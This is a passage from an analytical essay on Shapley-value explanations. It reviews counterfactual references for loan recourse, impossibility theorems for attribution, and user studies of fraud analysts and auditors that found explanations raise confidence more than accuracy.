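counterfactual-ability = −c(x, x*)

Here x* is the cheapest accepted input she can reach by following the advice, and c is the cost of getting there. They measure cost in quantiles, so moving from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income costs 0.2, and add up the costs over the features. The simulated person changes only the k features with the largest positive attributions, moves each in the recommended direction, and divides her effort among them at random. In a second version she divides it in proportion to the attributions. (The printed formula for these moves has a minus sign that would send her the wrong way, which is presumably a slip.)

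The experiments used an XGBoost model trained on each of three datasets: HELOC, with 23 features and 9,871 people; Lending Club, with 20 features and about 1.4 million loans; and Wine Quality, with 11 features and 4,898 wines. Counterfactual SHAP used the 100 nearest training examples that the model accepted as references, while the strongest competitor used 100 random accepted examples. For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, the table gives the percentage in which Counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one, in percentage points.

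| Features changed | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

The advantage is modest on the credit data. If there are no ties, a difference of 6.4 means that the method wins 53 percent of the comparisons and loses 47. On both credit datasets, someone who acts only on the main reason does slightly better when the references are random accepted people. Albini and colleagues write that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets, but these figures support that claim only for people who change at least two features.

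Using only the nearest accepted person as the reference can give worse results. On HELOC, it lowers the figure for five features from 6.4 to −31.7. Albini and colleagues suggest that so few points describe the approval boundary poorly. The best number of neighbours was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

The test also changes both the references and the directions. Counterfactual SHAP calculates directions for each person, while its competitors use one direction per feature for everybody, taken from the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain comes from the references. The directions seem to matter a great deal in the wine data. With 1,000 neighbours, the two methods compare each wine with much the same group, because 1,000 must be a large share of the accepted wines in a training set of 3,428. Yet Counterfactual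 SHAP scores −37.0 for five features.

The applicants are simulated and can change any feature, including ones that real people can't. They stop each change at exactly the right point, although the explanation doesn't show how much to change.

### Letting the user's aims choose the references

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that choosing the right references requires knowing who is asking and why. To find out what a model has learned, he recommends the marginal distribution, because impossible composites such as teenage grandmothers do little harm for that purpose. For questions about the world, he recommends the conditional distribution if causal relationships are unknown. For planning an action, he prefers what he calls the interventional distribution, which describes how the remaining features would vary if someone actually set the others to given values. Many papers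 use "interventional" for the marginal payoff instead. Using Watson's distribution requires knowing which features influence which, though in his experiments he assumed only a rough order, such as age and sex before savings.

The user then specifies a group of references by three things: the outcome to contrast with, the features to hold more or less fixed, and how the others may vary. Her preferences enter as a utility u(a, h) for each action a and each possible state of affairs h, and her beliefs as probabilities p. Watson's procedure computes the attributions φ for several candidate groups and keeps the group with the highest value of

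r = max over a of Σ p(h | φ) · u(a, h)

Watson's credit example shows why ordinary references can fail to explain a rejection. Ruth, an imaginary applicant, has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, but the lender requires 0.74. The average in the dataset is 0.70, so standard Shapley values explain why she did slightly better than average. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics and score at least 0.76. Her loan's duration, about twice the references' average, then gets −0.115 in log odds, while the amount she asked for gets +0.061. He concludes that she should ask for a shorter loan, but doesn't report testing one in the model. The figures also look incomplete, because all seven attributions add up to −0.08, whereas the gap to any applicant with a score of 0.76 is about −0.16.

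In Watson's medical example, two patients named Bert and Ernie have identical records and a high predicted risk that their diabetes will progress. Bert can't give up bread and pasta, and Ernie can't give up meat. Watson uses a different reference group for each man. Bert's attributions are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, while Ernie's are 43 and 67. Bert is therefore steered to a low-fat diet, which Watson associates with weight loss, and Ernie to a low-carbohydrate diet, which he associates with lower blood pressure. Watson counts this as a success because each man gets advice he is willing to follow. But the attributions were changed to fit the men's tastes, even though the model and their records are the same. Watson also doesn't describe the two reference groups.

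His third example raises the same worry more sharply. He trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A 21-year-old Black defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers for bias. Suing is worth 5 to him if the software is biased and −1 if it isn't, so at even odds its expected value is 2. When Watson used 356 young defendants with prior offences but below-median risk as the references, the difference in race's attribution between Black and white defendants was significantly larger than with the whole dataset. Both sets of references led to the advice to sue, but Watson prefers the narrower one because its expected value is higher.

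That preference seems mistaken. The value is higher only because the explanation makes bias look more likely. If the explanation raised the probability from 50 to 80 percent, the value of suing would rise from 2 to 3.8, whether or not the software was biased. A procedure that tries several groups and keeps the one with the highest value will tend to select encouraging evidence. Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias and replies that some groups will be empty, that small groups give unstable estimates, and that users must state their choices openly. The first two points don't help when several large groups are available. Openness helps if the user also discloses the groups she tried and rejected.

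### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) raise the strongest objection to all such methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that, like SHAP, satisfy efficiency (which they call completeness) and linearity across models. They consider a user who wants to infer from the attributions how the output would respond, such as whether the output would fall, if a feature moved within some interval around its present value.

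The two main assumptions are that some of the references lie outside that interval and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave differently inside and outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

The conclusion is that the user's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 in the worst case over the possible models. Sensitivity is her chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is her chance of correctly concluding that there is none. Random guessing also gives a total of 1, because someone who says "yes" at random 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

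An example with one feature shows why. An applicant uses 60 percent of her credit limit, the reference applicants use 40 percent of theirs, and the lender accepts a risk of at most 25 percent.

| Credit used | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 27.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% (the references) | 20% | 20% |

The attribution is 10 points under both models because it depends only on the first and last rows. But using a little less credit lowers her risk under model A and raises it under model B.

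Choosing nearby references does little to avoid the problem. The theorem assumes a fixed reference distribution, so it doesn't formally apply to Counterfactual SHAP as a whole. Albini and colleagues show that their method isn't linear once the references depend on the model, since two models may accept different people. But if models A and B agree everywhere at or below 50 percent and reject everyone above it, they accept the same people and give them the same scores. Counterfactual SHAP then returns identical attributions and directions for both models, however close the references are.

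Nearby references do offer a different kind of assurance, since the same model would accept the applicant if her record became identical to an accepted neighbour's. This follows from the neighbour's score and doesn't depend on the attributions. The assurance is lost if she copies only the top two features or aims for an average of 100 neighbours.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Its conclusion also weakens if we know more about the model. If the lender constrained the effect of credit use the way Nair and colleagues constrained the effect of credit history, model B would be impossible, and the applicant would at least know that using less credit can't hurt their application.

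*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) finds a second conflict, which also affects LIME. We want an attribution to point towards an achievable improvement and to change only slightly when the input does. Suppose a model approves people with either a low or a high value of some feature. Rejected applicants just below the middle should lower it and those just above should raise it, so at some point the advice must change abruptly between two nearly identical people. This can happen with a quadratic function but not with a linear one.

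### Running the model on the proposed change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the user's question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. Cheon and colleagues do this with their responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been refused. Having two loans or none would lead to approval but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. Any feature with a positive score can be changed on its own in at least one way that leads to approval. If all the scores are 0, the applicant must change several features together or has no way to get approved, and the lender can stop sending her reasons that look like advice.

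Attributions can still help to find a good change, as long as someone then checks it. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) starts with counterfactuals from any existing algorithm, which often alter more features than necessary. It matches people to counterfactuals in the way that requires the least total change, then uses Shapley values computed against the matched references to select which changes to keep. In tests on four datasets, the trimmed plans had the full effect of the originals with 26 to 45 percent of the feature changes. Shapley values with the training set as references never reached the full effect, and neither did those with randomly matched counterfactuals, so it matters which counterfactual each person is matched to.

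*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from a change that turns a refusal into an approval and dividing the improvement among the features that changed. It focuses on the part of the improvement that two features produce only together, which the ordinary Shapley value splits equally. The older Aumann–Shapley rule, which gives the method its name, follows the change in small steps along a straight path. If the joint effect is a × b² and both features go from 0 to 1, the equal split gives each 1/2, while the step-by-step rule gives a 1/3 and b 2/3. This may describe more fairly how a successful change worked, but someone has to find that change first.

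### A better record or a better borrower

Every method so far edits a model's inputs. A real applicant can't close the gap in our example by replacing a six with a one, because she has already opened the accounts. She can only wait until they are more than two years old, and her income and debts may change in the meantime. Watson cites a result by Karimi and colleagues that advice that ignores causal relationships guarantees success only if the features a person changes have no effect on any others.

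The paper by You et al. shows how easily a change in a model's output can be confused with a change in a person's life. One of its theorems states that the payoff measures a causal effect, which is correct for the effect of setting the model's inputs on its output. The ethics statement warns against reading the attributions as causal effects, which is also correct because the warning concerns effects on people's lives.

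An applicant who makes the recommended change may not become more likely to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines what happens when many people follow the advice and the lender then retrains its model on the new data. Some features, such as a steady income, cause repayment, and others are only signs of it. If many applicants acquire a sign without becoming more likely to repay, it stops predicting repayment and no longer helps applicants under the new model. In one of the paper's examples, the lender again rejects everyone who followed the advice and whose value on a causal feature is below a certain threshold. Without further assumptions, the paper's guarantee that advice stays valid covers only advice that aims to improve the outcome itself, not just the prediction.

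A lender that wants to advise people it has refused therefore needs more than a list of attributions. It should test the exact change it recommends on the model, state the size and direction of that change, and say how long it will honour the result. It should also check that the change would make repayment more likely. Otherwise, the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused under next year's model.

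## Fraud reviewers shown eight versions of Shapley explanations

People who check a model's decisions also use explanations. An online retailer, for example, may let a model approve safe payments and reject the riskiest ones, but leave doubtful cases to fraud analysts. The analysts see the model's score, and an explanation is supposed to help them decide whether to follow that score.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether the choice of payoff function matters to fraud reviewers. They recruited 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. About two thirds of the participants already knew Shapley explanations.

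### One screen, eight explanations

The cases came from five datasets: German Credit, HELOC, Adult, a set of maternal health records and a confidential set of card payments. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model on each dataset. Every participant saw different versions of the explanations in random order, without knowing which was which. Some cases came with no explanation.

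The screen always had the same layout, with the model's risk score, where that score fell among all scores, and the details of the case. A bar chart showed the four largest attributions, with short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants marked the case as a risk or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The versions differed only in where they got values for the absent features. The version closest to FAE draws them from cases whose model scores fall in a chosen range, much as Merrick and Taly compared a refused applicant with accepted ones. The paper calls this version "filtered conditional", but the condition applies to the model's output, not to the features that are present.

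### More confidence but no better decisions

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a ratio below 1 means a decrease. For example, if reviewers feel strongly confident in 40 percent of cases without an explanation, their odds of strong confidence are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise these odds to 1.05, which corresponds to 51 percent of cases.

In the table, the accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version to showing no explanation. The clarity ratios compare each version to the average version, because reviewers can't rate clarity without an explanation.

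| Source of absent values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Feature averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| All possible values, equally weighted (as in IME) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases (as in KernelSHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real cases, one feature at a time (as in QII) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases similar on the present features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
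| Counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with model scores in a chosen range (filtered) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanations significantly changed the reviewers' accuracy. Conditional, counterfactual and average-based explanations clearly raised their confidence. The reviewers found QII's references clearest, although QII creates the least realistic composites of the versions that use real data.

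However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for QII's references, calculated from the paper's standard errors, is about 0.81 to 1.74. If reviewers get 80 percent of cases right without explanations, this corresponds to 77 to 87 percent with them. For the filtered version, the interval is 0.54 to 1.15, or 69 to 82 percent. The clearest version could therefore still improve accuracy by a useful amount, but the version closest to FAE seems unlikely to improve it much.

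The filtered version also has an awkward combination of ratings. Participants tended to call it confusing, yet they were, if anything, more confident with it than with no explanation. (The interval for its confidence ratio only just excludes 1.)

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that people followed wrong scores more often. Participants were much less likely to be right when the model's score was further from the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.19. That could mean they trusted the model's wrong scores, or that the same cases were hard for both them and the model.

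The two versions that raised confidence most, the conditional and the counterfactual, were also the most likely to name the wrong main reason. Calculating each explanation in full would have been too slow, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions and compared the predictions with a detailed KernelSHAP calculation for the same payoff function. The leading feature matched 90 percent of the time for the filtered version, but only 63 percent for the conditional version and 53 percent for the counterfactual one. This weakens the paper's claim that the differences between versions come from their definitions and not from approximation errors.

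### Explanations that score well on paper

The filtered version did best on several measures that researchers often use to compare explanation methods without human participants. It was the sparsest, meaning that it concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, and the most contrastive. "Contrastive" has a narrower meaning here than in FAE. It refers to how much the attributions change, relative to the model's output, when altering the input changes the decision. But the filtered version was also the least stable under small changes to the input.

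The researchers then checked whether explanations with better scores got better ratings, controlling for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when the explanation was sparser, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such measures to predict clarity. Their failure to predict confidence matters less, because a method that makes people more confident without making them more accurate should not score highly anyway.

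### How much of FAE did the experiment test?

The experiment tested the choice of references but left out most of what Merrick and Taly recommend alongside it. Participants didn't choose the contrast, and they couldn't tell which one they had because they didn't know which version they were seeing. The screen as described has no groups of references or confidence intervals.

This may partly explain why the filtered version seemed confusing. If the model flagged a payment of 900 dollars and the explanation compared it with other large payments that the model considers safe, the amount would get a small attribution. A reviewer who assumed a comparison with all payments would wonder why such a large amount hardly counts. That assumption would be natural, because the explanation appears next to a chart of everyone's scores and reason codes that call a value "high". Nobody in the experiment saw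 a label such as "compared with payments the model considers safe", which might have helped.

Some professionals do seem to want a choice of comparison. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with clinicians about heart-disease predictions. Most thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview, and they wanted counterfactuals available when the prediction seemed uncertain. One suggested showing SHAP by default with counterfactuals a click away. We can't infer from these stated preferences whether the clinicians would make better decisions.

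The task also limits how much any attribution could help. The reviewers had to decide whether a case was risky, whereas an attribution describes why the model gave its score. Even a perfect explanation of the score helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad reason for it. The explanation adds little when the model relies on evidence that an experienced analyst would check anyway.

### Earlier experiments with fraud analysts

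Two earlier experiments gave LIME and SHAP explanations to professionals doing their normal work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to review payments for which a retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for decision-tree models.

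Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were right in 62 percent of cases with the data alone and 51 percent once they saw the score. With explanations, their accuracy was 57 to 60 percent, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The score cut the average review from 60 to 45 seconds.

The analysts were also more likely to disagree that an explanation sped up the review when it came from LIME. One likely reason is that LIME's explanations were repetitive. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and the most common feature appeared in 90 percent of them. SHAP's explanations used 89 features.

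Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, and analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also set the cost of missing a fraud at three times the value of the payment, and the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the value of the payment, to reflect the chance of losing the sale and the customer.

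They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost to mistakes | Fraud caught | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 49% | 51 |
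| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 41% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 39% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 39% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 30% | 62 |

The genuine explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and the fake ones did about as well. With genuine explanations, the analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud, by around ten percentage points, but this drop was not statistically significant. Each condition included only about 75 fraudulent payments (15 percent of the total), so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

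Analysts still became more confident. They were sure of their decision in 24 percent of cases with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the increase. But the fake explanations came last, and confidence fell back to about the score-only level. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a fake one, although this didn't help them catch fraud.

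In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted features matched their organisation's past decisions. They also suggested using the attributions to rearrange the screen so that they wouldn't have to scan the entire transaction.

All three fraud studies found that explanations raise confidence more reliably than they improve accuracy, but the studies aren't independent. Sérgio Jesus is an author of all three, and the two older ones used the same three analysts.

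### Where else confidence rises

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a text written by a language model.

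| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved reviewers' accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase, with no improvement in accuracy.

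Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations improved decisions. Eighty people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right, compared with 72.5 percent for those who also saw explanations written by a language model. The group with explanations also corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, while the other group corrected 27.5 percent.

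This may be because a reader can check a written argument against the question and find the step that fails, whereas a bar chart that attributes 0.3 to the delivery address contains no argument to check. The analyst has to work out why that address would suggest fraud and whether the suspicion makes sense in this case.

These experiments also show why users' opinions are weak evidence. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's prediction, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey didn't measure whether they trusted the right predictions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found no significant correlation between users' trust in an AI system and whether they relied on it appropriately. However, people who better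 understood which features mattered performed better, so attributions might help those who learn from them.

### Looking for faults in a model

An auditor, unlike a fraud analyst, wants to know what is wrong with the model, so an explanation of its reasoning is direct evidence. For example, the classifier relied on words like "Posting" to recognise atheists, and anyone who sees that word at the top of a list can tell that something is wrong.

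In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well people find faults they don't expect. They trained image models to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a planted signal.

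Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty models was 4. With SmoothGrad, the gradient-based attribution method, the median was 3, whether or not participants had the warning. Attributions made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

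The experiment didn't include LIME or SHAP, and a stripe in a photograph differs from a column in a table. But the experiment reveals a difficulty for FAE too. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using attributions to confirm a suspicion to choose an input that contains the suspected signal. Similarly, an auditor who uses FAE has to choose references that differ from the input in the suspicious feature, so she needs some idea of what to suspect.

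### Noticing bias without correcting it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) used tabular data and additive attributions, so their experiment is closer to FAE's examples. They added an artificial link between gender and repayment to loan records, then trained logistic regressions on them. The 350 participants predicted whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. The model used gender directly for some participants and, for others, the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

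Attributions helped people notice the bias when gender was in the list, but not when university was a proxy for gender. In both cases, people who saw attributions approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the unfair predictions. Accuracy also rose, but only because the researchers had built the bias into the repayment records that defined a correct answer.

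The attributions became useful once participants learned that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. With that information, people who saw attributions judged the model less fair and approved more women. People who received the same information without attributions also recognised the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. An attribution shows where the university counted against a particular applicant, so it helps a reviewer identify which decisions to overturn, which knowing about the bias alone does not.

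Recent experiments have revealed bias more directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) had 48 people make imaginary parole decisions. Their decisions were significantly fairer when the screen stated how ethnically biased the AI was than when they decided alone. But adding the bias display to the AI's recommendations improved fairness only marginally, so most of the gain may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced across groups. The participants also didn't have to find the bias themselves, and the bias figures they saw were randomly generated.

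Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that other information can easily hide bias. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7 percent, lower than the 94.8 percent it would reach by predicting that everyone passes. The 83 participants saw eight predictions, with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful information about the model and its data. Those who saw the most information agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

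Attributions would have helped here, but the researchers deliberately left them out. The model has the same form as f_both, the rule that hires only men who lift well, because it predicts failure only when two features occur together. If we compare a Black man with a white woman, race and gender each get half the difference, and his grades get nothing. Participants would probably have noticed this, as they did when gender was in the list of reasons for a loan decision. The loan experiment also gives reason to doubt that noticing would have made their own decisions fairer.

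### Audits that test the decision itself

Some newer audits rely less on reading single explanations. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes OSCAR, a method that ranks the regions of an image by attribution across an entire dataset. It compares the audited model's rankings with those of a model trained to predict a sensitive trait. If the same regions rank highly for both models, the audited model may be relying on that trait.

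*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses attributions only to explain the biased decisions it finds. Its audit finds them by altering an applicant's protected features and their proxies and observing what happens. The size of the raw attributions did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. This makes sense for any decision with a cut-off, because a small attribution can change the outcome of a borderline case while a large one may leave a clear case unchanged.

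None of these experiments let people choose the references, so FAE's central idea remains untested as an auditing tool. A fair test would need auditors with time to explore, like the 45 students who examined image generators over three weeks in *WeAudit* (2025). Researchers could give such a group a model with a hidden fault and let half of them choose their own comparisons. If the model were the hiring rule f_both, researchers could count how many auditors think of comparing the hired man with a woman who lifts equally well, which attributes the decision entirely to sex.
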